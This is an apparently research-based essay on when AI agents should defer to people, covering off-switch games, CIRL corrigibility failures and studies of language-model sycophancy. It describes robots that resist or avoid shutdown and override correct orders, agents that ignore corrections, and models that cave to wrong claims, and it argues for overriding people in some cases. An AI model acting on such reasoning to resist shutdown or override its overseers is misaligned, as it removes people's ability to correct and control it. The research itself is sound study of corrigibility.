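Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. The standard risk score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return within 30 days.

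| Who gets admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Those with a score above 1 | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Those with a score above 7 | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' accuracy was low partly because they were cautious. Following the rule with 79% accuracy would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, while the doctors sent home only 1%. But admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been nearly as safe as the doctors' decisions, with fewer unnecessary admissions. An agent that compared only these results might reasonably decide to override the doctors.

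The test shows that that agent would miss useful information that the doctors had and the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in two (p < 0.001). This result doesn't depend on how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to admit a healthy one. The doctors were still less accurate than the score.

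The other 956 pairs provide no evidence, mostly because the doctors admitted 86% of all patients and so usually made the same decision for both patients in a pair. The doctors' extra knowledge also may not be side information for every agent. If it came from the patient's age or an old diagnosis, an agent with the full medical record could use it too.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome. This could matter here, because urgent treatment in hospital counts as a bad outcome and admitted patients can get it more easily. They argue that the study's design reduces a related problem with the recorded outcomes, since a different specialist usually decides on the treatment and the data include patients who returned after being sent home. The test is also harder to use when there are many facts about each case, because fewer cases will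 be nearly identical.

With enough data, the test would detect the nurse's extra knowledge. When she gave different verdicts on two orders with identical records, one safe and one unsafe, she would be right about both about 80% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. But so would the other nurse, who has a 67% chance of being right about every patient. From a positive result, the agent can conclude that the nurse's objections contain information it lacks, but not which objections to accept, so it would still have to ask her about the wristband.

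## How a wrong estimate leads to wrong overrides and wrong concessions

An agent can misjudge a person's reliability and still make the right choice about who decides. The off-switch game, a simple model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows when such an error starts to do harm. In the game, a robot is unsure whether an action would help or hurt a person, and its only aim is to get her what she wants. It can act at once, which gives her no chance to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

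Suppose the action is worth +1 with a probability of 60% and −1 otherwise, and the person judges it correctly with probability q. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot waits, she allows a good action with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so waiting is worth

0.6 × q − 0.4 × (1 − q) = q − 0.4

Waiting is therefore better than acting when q is above 0.6. As in the earlier example with two options, the threshold is the robot's own chance of being right.

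A wrong estimate of q matters only when the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of 0.6. The robot then loses the difference between the true q and 0.6.

| True q | Robot's estimate | What the robot does | Average value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | waits | 0.50 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | acts | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | waits | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | acts | 0.20 | none |

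If the person does at least as well as a coin flip, overrating her loses at most 0.1 per action here, while underrating her can lose up to 0.4. If the robot is instead 90% sure of its action, and rightly so, overrating her can lose up to 0.4 and underrating her at most 0.1.

The robot's confidence in its action has to be accurate too. Suppose it correctly estimates that the person is right 85% of the time, but thinks the action has a 90% chance of being good when the real chance is 60%. It will act without waiting for her and lose an average of 0.25 per action compared with waiting.

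### What makes a robot wait

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, a robot that waits for her decision never does worse than one that acts or switches itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. But a robot that is certain of the action's value has nothing to learn from her, so it waits only if it believes she never makes a mistake.

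For people who do make mistakes, they use the noisily rational choice model and assume that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

σ² × s − |μ| × P(C)

P(C) is the probability that the person reverses what the robot would have done by itself. The number s is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value. The first term is what the robot gains because her interventions depend on how good the action is. The second is what it would lose if her interventions were random.

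A robot waits for a person's decision when it is uncertain and the person is reliable, but not when it is confident and the person is unreliable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

Designers could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, this extra uncertainty made the robot wait more and help less, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) studied an agent that isn't sure which of two games it is playing. The agent generally asked a person more often when it was less certain, but the combinations of uncertainty and human reliability at which it asked differed greatly between pairs of games.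 A threshold for asking that suits one task may therefore be wrong for another.

### When some mistakes are worse than others

Every mistake in the example above is equally bad, but some are worse than others in an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025). An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so it is 90% sure that she wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice never errs, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, where 45 is the average value of a booking she wants. Asking gains only 0.5, so the assistant does better by not asking if she answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time.

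Turning down a good hotel loses 45 on average, while booking a bad one loses 5. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure the hotel is good, and Alice, who answers wrongly 2% of the time, says no. There is now an 84% chance that she doesn't want the hotel, but the assistant would still book it, because wrongly turning it down loses nine times as much as wrongly booking it. If both errors were equally bad, the assistant would defer to anyone who was right more than 90% of the time.

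The 1.2% figure assumes that Alice is as likely to turn down a wonderful hotel by mistake as one she hardly cares about. A noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If Alice erred this way, the assistant would do better by asking her unless she answered wrongly more than about 8% of the time. An agent therefore needs to know how serious a person's mistakes are as well as how often she makes them.

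Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from listening to her. If an assistant maximizes expected value and updates by Bayes' rule, it can expect to do at least as well by hearing her answer and then deciding for itself as by never asking. But depending on its prior, it may ignore her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped that uncertainty would make robots defer even if their designers couldn't specify exactly what people want. Neth replies that the designers would instead have to specify the right prior, which is presumably just as hard.

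### A robot that learns from orders

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given, but Milli and colleagues study a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders. In each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot either carries it out or picks another. Each action has features, such as the temperature, price and noise of a heating schedule, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them. She knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them. The robot's action in one round doesn't affect the choices in the next.

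Obedience here is the probability that the robot carries out the order. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot gets, on average, than it would by carrying out the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of 0, so any robot that does better must sometimes disobey.

A robot with a correct model does as well as one that always obeys if the person always gives the best order, and better otherwise. After each order, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, averages the weights it considers possible, and picks the best action for that average. As its estimate approaches the true weights, it ends up following only the orders that are best for the person.

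The simulations had ten actions with ten features and random weights. Milli and colleagues set β to 2, but their β is the inverse of the one used here, so the equivalent value is 0.5. The robot got more reward than an obedient one, and its obedience fell as it learned. When the person was less reliable, the robot's advantage was larger in the end because her orders left more room for improvement, but it grew more slowly because each order gave less information about what she wanted.

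### What happens when β is wrong

The full Bayesian calculation can be too demanding in complex settings, so the simulated robot used maximum likelihood, which is simpler. This method uses no prior and picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot takes the same actions whatever positive β it assumes.

Since choices depend only on the product of β and the values, a robot that assumes a β four times too low will estimate weights four times too large. Multiplying the value of every action by four doesn't change which one is best.

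A Bayesian robot can't freely rescale the weights like this, because its prior already specifies how large they are likely to be. For this robot, β determines how much an order counts against the prior. In the earlier thermostat example, the agent was 80% sure that the homeowner preferred 20 degrees when she set the dial to 23. It would obey her if it assumed a β of 2, but override her if it assumed 0.5. A maximum-likelihood agent would obey in both cases, because a preference for 23 explains her choice better.

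Milli and colleagues also prove that the maximum-likelihood robot, if its weights are limited in size, obeys the first order whenever some set of weights would make the ordered action best. A Bayesian robot may refuse that order because of its prior. They see this as a reason to prefer maximum likelihood, the simpler method, since it gives people the benefit of the doubt at the start.

However, the maximum-likelihood robot is safe from a wrong β only if β is wrong by the same factor for every order. If the human's consistency varies between orders, a robot that assumes a single β can still rank her options wrongly, as in the earlier example with options A, B and C.

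### When the robot is missing a feature

Suppose the homeowner orders schedules that keep the boiler quiet at night, but the robot's model of her preferences includes only temperature and price. The robot fits this model to her orders as closely as it can, picks the schedule that scores best on those two features, and overrides her when she orders a quieter one.

In the simulations, a robot with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes got less reward than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than necessary, but still eventually reached the maximum advantage. Extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order as the right choice, and with enough orders it learns that those features don't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

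They also propose a test for missing features:

1. The robot obeys for an initial period, which was ten orders in the simulation.
2. For each of these orders, it works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received.
3. If its choice nearly always matches the order, it starts acting on its own estimates. Otherwise it is probably missing a feature, and it keeps obeying.

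A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always follow a first order, and the test relies on this. In the simulation, a robot that used the test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

However, the robot can pass the test even if its model of the world is badly wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly. When the obedient period ends, it performs the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

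### Why a low β can be both safe and harmful

Ghosal and colleagues advise assuming a low β when in doubt, but in the thermostat example the low β made the agent override the homeowner. The two results seem to conflict because they assume different priors.

Ghosal and colleagues assume a uniform prior when they claim that a low β is still a good choice with a perfectly rational person. The robot favours no answer before she gives feedback, so a low β makes it less confident in what it learns but doesn't pull it towards a different answer. If the robot starts with a strong prior, a low β reduces how much her corrections change its beliefs.

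The table shows how many times in a row the homeowner would have to set the dial to 23 before the agent thought she probably wanted 23. As before, she prefers one temperature to the other by 2 points.

| Assumed β | Agent starts undecided | Agent starts 80% sure that she wants 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7 |

If she really wants 23, an undecided agent obeys at once with any of these β values. An agent that starts 80% sure she wants 20 and assumes a β of 0.1 overrides six correct settings before it obeys. If she wants 20 but turns the dial to 23 by accident, an agent that starts 80% sure she wants 20 accepts the mistake if it assumes a β of 2, but correctly stays at 20 if it assumes 0.5.

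An agent therefore shouldn't use the same cautious β for everything. It can assume a low β when it is gradually learning her tastes and has no strong opinion about them. When it decides whether to obey an order, it needs its best estimate of how reliable she is about such orders. It should also check how much of its disagreement with her comes from its prior. If the designers only guessed at the 80%, that figure is a poor reason to override her.

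### Errors that a better β can't fix

A robot sometimes ignores corrections no matter how reliable it thinks the person is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. Only the person knows which shape she wants. For the first shape, the next block has to go on the side. The second shape needs one block on the side and one on top, in either order.

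Suppose she wants the first shape, but the robot thinks there is only a 25% chance of that. She puts her block on the side. The robot assumes she is simply building, not trying to tell it anything, so it expects her to make this move always if she wants the first shape and half the time if she wants the second. By Bayes' rule, its estimate of the chance that she wants the first shape rises only to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%. The robot then adds the block that completes the second shape. Putting her block on top instead would also lead to the second shape. Raising β doesn't help, because both moves are equally good for someone who wants the second shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, she can't stop it from building that shape.

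To solve this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat her moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the second shape would put the block on top, because that would leave the robot in no doubt, so the robot takes a block on the side to mean the first shape. They prove that, in a certain class of tasks, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step whatever the robot believed before. The reasoning assumes that people choose their moves with the robot in mind. If she wanted the second shape but put a block on the side without thinking about the robot, the robot would wrongly conclude that she wanted the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot is still easier to correct, because it responds more to what people do.

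Carey describes a more serious failure, in which the robot's reward function is wrong. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. The person knows which outcome the risky action would have. But in 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. It then rates the risky action above the safe one whichever outcome would occur, so no order can make it take the safe one. Even if the person always gives the best order, the average result is −1.05.

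An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot ignores the person because its faulty reward function gives carrying on a higher value than shutting down in every case the robot considers possible. It doesn't underestimate her, since it assumes she gives the best order at least 99% of the time. The proofs that waiting or learning can't hurt don't apply here, because they assume the robot has the right reward function and prior.

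If the robot has to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action every time and switch off any robot that disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situations where the switch works, it will, and the average becomes negative again.

Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down instead of doing its job. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that total. Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module that programmers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the program contained large errors. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove the module.

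### When the agent has finished learning

Suppose a robot is 60% sure of its judgment and defers to someone who is right 90% of the time. After watching her for years, it is 95% sure and stops deferring. If its confidence is justified, she should want this. But if its prior or its model of her behaviour is wrong, years of evidence may only have made it sure of the wrong answer. It will then resist correction, as would a robot that had the wrong goal from the start. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference.

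A robot that expects to learn more may also resist being switched off, because staying on would let it act on what it learns later. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows how this can happen in an off-switch game with 100 rounds. In the first round, the person tells the robot to shut down. If that were the only round, the robot would comply. With 99 more to come, it stays on without acting and proposes something else in the next round.

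Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person also answer "wait". An order to shut down then means that no other action is worth proposing, so the robot has no reason to stay on. But this works only if the robot trusts the person to choose correctly between "wait" and "off". Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes when judging long plans, which would give the robot more reason to ignore them.

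The objection shows that uncertainty is a weak safeguard against a bad prior, because an agent can lose its uncertainty without correcting the prior. It doesn't show that agents will learn the wrong thing. If an agent's model is right, Milli and colleagues' result applies, and the agent disobeys only when an order is not the best one.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case. Not running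 it is worth 0.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives an average of 1 over all four combinations. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

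She makes no reasoning mistakes in this example. But if the assistant always asks, her answer is the better one in only two of the four combinations, because she can't see the code. An agent that estimated her reliability from her rationality alone would overestimate it.

Giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. If she can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking. When it asks, she can work out which kind of code it has and use her more precise knowledge of the version to decide. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33, but she loses the chance to refuse in half of the cases.

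Garber and colleagues show that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the person everything it has seen. In the file example, one sentence about the code would be enough, so the possible loss from deferring matters most when people can answer only yes or no, or when the assistant knows more than it can explain. If the assistant can say a little more but not everything, it may even defer less. Their model has only one round and assumes that asking takes no time and the person is rational. They also warn that the payoffs may leave out some of what the person cares about, so the plan with the highest average payoff may not be the one she would want.

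Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that an agent learning what a person wants will shut down when it should under several conditions, including that the agent knows what she has observed and that she never asks it to shut down unnecessarily. Neither condition held in the earlier hospital example, because the agent couldn't see the wristbands and the nurse was sometimes wrong.

### A fixed leaning towards obedience

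Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a much stronger leaning towards obedience than the temporary one Milli and colleagues recommend. The agent has five separate goals, ranked by priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Each goal has enough weight that no gain on lower goals can make up for violating it.

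Nayebi proves that, in a single-round off-switch game, such an agent always waits for the person when it can, no matter how often she errs or what she knows. It doesn't need to estimate her reliability, so it can't get the estimate wrong.

An agent that always waits for the person is instead exposed to her mistakes. Nayebi proves that an agent can obey perfectly and still do harm on average, and that a disobedient agent can do good. To guarantee that the agent does no harm on average, Nayebi has to assume that the person switches it off whenever she should expect that to be better. In the first example of this section, always waiting is worth q − 0.4, which is negative if she is right less than 40% of the time. If the agent is rightly 95% sure, waiting for someone who is right 70% of the time is worth 0.25 less per action than acting on its own judgment.

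A safety margin would favor deference less strongly. Suppose the agent overrides someone only if its confidence is more than 20 percentage points above its estimate of her reliability. When every action is worth +1 or −1 and both estimates are accurate, the agent loses at most 0.2 per action by using the margin. But it never wrongly overrides her unless its two estimates are off by more than 20 points in total. In the earlier example, the robot was 90% sure when it should have been 60% sure, and the person was right 85% of the time. With this margin, the robot would have waited for her.

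But a margin can't protect against Carey's faulty robot, which is certain it should carry on. For orders to stop, a fixed rule seems better than an estimate, because a mistaken stop usually loses one task, while a mistaken refusal to stop may do permanent damage. A car in the fast lane of a motorway is one exception, because "stop" would have to mean pulling over safely. For everyday orders, a margin seems more sensible, because the losses from always obeying would add up.

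Even a fixed rule has to specify whose orders count, or the car would stop whenever the toddler told it to. The designers could give only the parents the authority to stop the car, without estimating the toddler's reliability.

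## How language models judge users who disagree with them

A chat model usually has to estimate a user's reliability during the conversation, whereas the robot in the off-switch game starts with an estimate. The model rarely has a record of which of the user's past answers were right, so it usually can't use methods that score people on their record. It has to rely on what users say about themselves, how sure they sound, whom they quote and what evidence they offer. Most research on how models respond to these clues is about sycophancy, which means agreeing with users more than the evidence warrants.

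### Guessing expertise from a question

Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested whether a model can tell how much a user knows about a topic from a single question. They gave GPT-4o questions from school and university exams and asked it to rate the sender's expertise on five levels, from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". They repeated each question five times, and agreement among the five answers was only 41 on one set of questions and 31 on the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. On the second set, the model also answered "unknown" 83% of the time. Some other prompting methods gave more consistent answers, but mostly because they took a majority vote over several attempts or nearly always produced "unknown".

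In a second test, the researchers assigned each simulated user one of five levels of expertise. Two existing methods identified the level correctly 16% to 22% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. This result was likely because the wording of a question did not depend on the user's level. Real novices may reveal their level by how they write. Cao and Huang point out that a novice can also look like an expert by copying a question full of jargon from the web, but they did not test how often this misleads a model.

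The proposed remedy is a system called PASSING, which asks users an average of 1.2 questions about things like what they already know and whether they decide step by step or by intuition. After asking, it correctly identified simulated users' level of expertise 77% to 87% of the time. It did so 56% to 77% of the time with human participants, but they were acting out a level from a list of concepts they were supposed to know, and real novices may answer differently.

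PASSING estimates expertise to pitch an explanation at the right level. An agent that faces an objection needs a narrower estimate of how likely this user is to be right about the disputed point. The nurse was right because she had read the wristband, which questions about her general knowledge of drugs would not have revealed.

### Claiming expertise and quoting an expert

Even if a model can't detect expertise, it might react when a user claims to have it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models (which anyone can download) multiple-choice questions that began with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time. In further tests, users also said they had beginner, intermediate or advanced knowledge of the question's subject.

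Users' stated expertise had a small effect on how often models agreed with them, and the direction of the effect varied between models. Wang and colleagues report that it changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points within any model, but their detailed results show a 7.2-point change for Pythia, which agreed with 51.3% of beginners' opinions and 58.5% of advanced users'. Llama 3.1 agreed slightly less with advanced users (45.8%) than with beginners (48.7%).

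Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a much larger effect with medical exam questions. After each question came a hint that a person with a certain medical rank thought the answer was, say, B. The hint was always wrong. On questions that three small open models had answered correctly without a hint, a board-certified physician's hint cut their accuracy to 15%, 29% and 34%. The drop became smaller with each step down in rank, from chief resident to third-year student to first-year student, whose hint had almost no effect. (The paper compares these figures with a baseline of about 60%, but that is accuracy on all questions. On the questions in this test, the models started at 100%.)

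The two experiments used different models and subjects, and the opinion came before the question in one and after it in the other. Also, the users in the first experiment described themselves, while the hints in the second came from someone else.

Two further results suggest that this last difference matters most. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with opinions from a third person, as in "A researcher in quantum computing … believes". The four models trained to follow instructions, out of seven tested, now agreed with advanced people 6 to 11 points more often than with beginners. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 21 ways of wording an opinion on 14 open models and 42,608 factual questions. Whether users called themselves experts or said they were not experts changed accuracy by at most 2 points. But when a wrong opinion came from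 "an expert in this area", accuracy fell by 16 points compared with the question alone, the second-largest drop of the 21.

| Study | Who holds the wrong opinion | Position | Effect of stated expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | the user | before the question | up to 7 points of agreement, in either direction |
| Seo and colleagues | the user | after the question | up to 2 points of accuracy |
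| Wang and colleagues | someone else | before the question | 6 to 11 points more agreement with advanced people in four of seven models |
| Joswin and colleagues | someone else | after the question | from almost none for a first-year student to the loss of most correct answers for a physician |

The position of the opinion can't be the main explanation, because in both positions users' claims about themselves had little effect while other people's expertise mattered. The position and the familiar job titles may each explain part of the gap between 11 points and the collapse in the medical test, but none of these papers tested either one separately.

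A model has little reason to treat the two kinds of claim so differently, because both are only text that the user typed and it can't check either. It may give too little weight to a cardiologist who objects in her own name and too much to a user who cites an invented cardiologist.

The user's own role may matter more when the user isn't asking for an answer. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), students asked seven models for study resources and professors asked for academic papers, and both mentioned a false statement in passing. When the models objected, they tended to be more direct with students than with professors about the statement being wrong. But the students and professors made different requests, so their roles may not have caused this difference. The models also objected less often when the statement supposedly came from a textbook than when it supposedly came from a friend.

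### Sounding sure and giving reasons

How confident users sounded had a clearer effect than what they said about their own expertise. Seo and colleagues found that "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive of their 21 wordings, whether the opinion was right or wrong. Giving less weight to users who sound unsure makes sense if users who sound sure are right more often, but the experiment can't test this because the researchers decided which opinions were right.

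The most persuasive wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was a wrong answer, average accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. The wording adds no evidence, and its "we" includes the model. Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may change the task, since a model could take it as a request to state what the group thinks.

Arguments that contain no evidence can also persuade a model. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) had simulated users challenge correct answers. Some users merely insisted on a different option, while others added an empty argument, such as that the wording of the question ruled out the other options. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 38% of its correct answers when users merely insisted and 72% when they added such an argument. Llama-3.1-8B gave up most of its correct answers either way (85% and 90%).

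### How sure the model was to begin with

By the basic deferral rule, a model should yield more readily when it is less sure of its own answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether models do this. They first asked each question 50 or 100 times and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of attempts that gave answer a. H is 0 if all attempts agree, 0.47 if nine in ten agree and the rest give one other answer, and 1 if the attempts split evenly between two answers.

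The researchers then let each model choose from four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked it to either keep its answer or switch. The table shows how often the models switched.

| Task | Seven models, H = 0 | Seven models, H above 0 | GPT-5.4, H = 0 | GPT-5.4, H above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
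| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

On average, the models switched more often when their answers had varied, but the size of the difference depended on the task. In diagnosis, where yielding to a wrong suggestion could be most harmful, GPT-5.4 switched about as often whether or not its answers had varied. Models were also more likely to switch to an option they had often picked in the first round. This fits Bayes' rule, because an option that already looked plausible needs less support.

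These rates come from a neutral request to consider an alternative. Models generally switched more often when the user said "I believe", and even more often when an attending physician or a panel of senior economists made the suggestion. For GPT-5.4, authority mattered mainly when its answers had varied.

Guo and colleagues call switching answers at an H of 0 pure sycophancy, but Saketos and colleagues found with medical questions that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If there is evidence that a model does this, and the model has access to it, that would be a good reason to reconsider a consistent answer when a reliable person objects.

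### The user as one source among several

Shapira and colleagues argue that agreeing with a mistaken user is one case of a more general and mostly useful behavior they call in-context updating, in which a model revises an answer because of information in the conversation. If they are right, a model that is easily swayed by users should also be easily swayed by textbooks and experts.

They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly, then added a sentence supporting a wrong option. To make the mistake believable, they used the wrong option that another model rated most plausible. The sentence attributed this answer to the user, a friend, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or the result of a lookup tool.

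Each of these sources led the models to change some answers. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from someone without credentials, such as a friend, but they followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's answer.

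A result from the lookup tool influenced the models particularly strongly. Gemini similarly gave more weight to its own search than to Karpathy's screenshots. But in this experiment, a user's report of the tool's result influenced most models nearly as much as the result itself.

In another test, the prompt said that the source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed it more often as this number rose. If the source picks each wrong option equally often and the model considers all options other than its own answer equally likely, the basic rule still applies. A model that is 80% sure of its answer should then follow the source at 90%, but not at 20% or 50%. Shapira and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with the models' confidence, so the test shows that models respond to a stated track record but not that they give it the right weight.

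The researchers also tested whether models agree in order to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. A user's wrong claim had about the same effect in both cases, although separate checks showed that the models could identify who would see their answers. This is evidence against flattery aimed at a particular reader, but training on human approval may still have created a habit of agreeing that persists when the user won't see the answer.

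### The trade-off between resisting and learning

A model that rejected every suggestion would avoid sycophancy but never learn from anyone. Shapira and colleagues therefore added questions that the model had answered incorrectly and paired them with suggestions of the correct answer, so that half of all the suggestions were right. The table shows how often two of the models accepted the suggestions.

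| Model | From the user | From a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better if we count only how often it gave in to users, but it also rejected most of what credible sources told it. If correct and wrong suggestions count equally, a model that accepted every correct one and no wrong one would accept 50% overall. On that assumption, Opus 5 can have accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions from credible sources, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

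That doesn't make Sonnet 5's choices unreasonable, because it had no way to know that sources the prompt described as trustworthy would be wrong half the time. Shapira and colleagues say we should judge a revision by the evidence available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, Sonnet 5's more serious problem is that it readily accepted claims that users gave no evidence for.

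The same trade-off appeared when the researchers tried to make individual models less sycophantic. They used prompts that warned only about the user's opinions, and they steered two open models by adding a fixed pattern to each model's internal activity while it ran. When these methods made a model follow users less, it usually followed credible sources less too. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

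### Switching off a thousand weights

To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed part of what produces sycophancy and checked what else changed. They worked on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each of which has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Setting a weight w to zero changes the model's loss on a response by roughly

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the loss, which is higher the less likely the model is to give that response. A large positive value means that the response would become less likely without this weight. The procedure had four steps:

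1. Collect 512 cases in which the model gave in to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted a correct one.
2. Use the formula to estimate, for each weight, how much less likely these responses would become without it.
3. Do the same for ordinary questions and instructions, and protect the weights that matter most for them.
4. Set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest scores for giving in.

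None of the 512 cases involved an expert, a textbook or a correct suggestion. If the chosen weights affected only responses to users, removing them should not have changed responses to other sources. The table shows the results before and after removal. The last two rows show how much a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
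|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given up to a user | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Shift towards a user's wrong claim | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Shift towards a reliable source's correct claim | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

A log-odds shift of 6.14 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 460, and a shift of 2.86 by about 17. For Llama, the influence of reliable, correct claims fell by 53% on the log-odds scale, while the influence of users' wrong claims fell by only 35%. The treatment therefore reduced useful learning more than it reduced sycophancy. For Qwen, the drops were 25% and 42%, so sycophancy fell more.

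General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation. Their scores on most tests of reading, knowledge and programming hardly changed, and they could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt. Removing 1,000 similar weights at random had almost no effect on how often they gave in.

The researchers then selected weights again using only cases in which the model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples, so the two behaviours depend only partly on the same weights.

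A prompt that told Llama to reflect before accepting the user's view reduced sycophancy more than this, but did wider damage. The share of answers Llama abandoned fell from 57.4% to 21.8%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 57.0% to 35.9%.

### Counting repairs as well as losses

The 21% and 78% figures include both answers that accepting a suggestion corrected and answers that it made wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measures these effects separately. The cave rate is the share of a model's correct answers that it abandons after a challenge, and the correction rate is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects.

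In the experiment, a model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer. The user sent this challenge after every answer, correct or not, so it gave no information about which answers were wrong. Any improvement had to come from the model reconsidering the question.

If a is the model's initial accuracy, c its correction rate and k its cave rate, the challenge changes accuracy by

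(1 − a) × c − a × k

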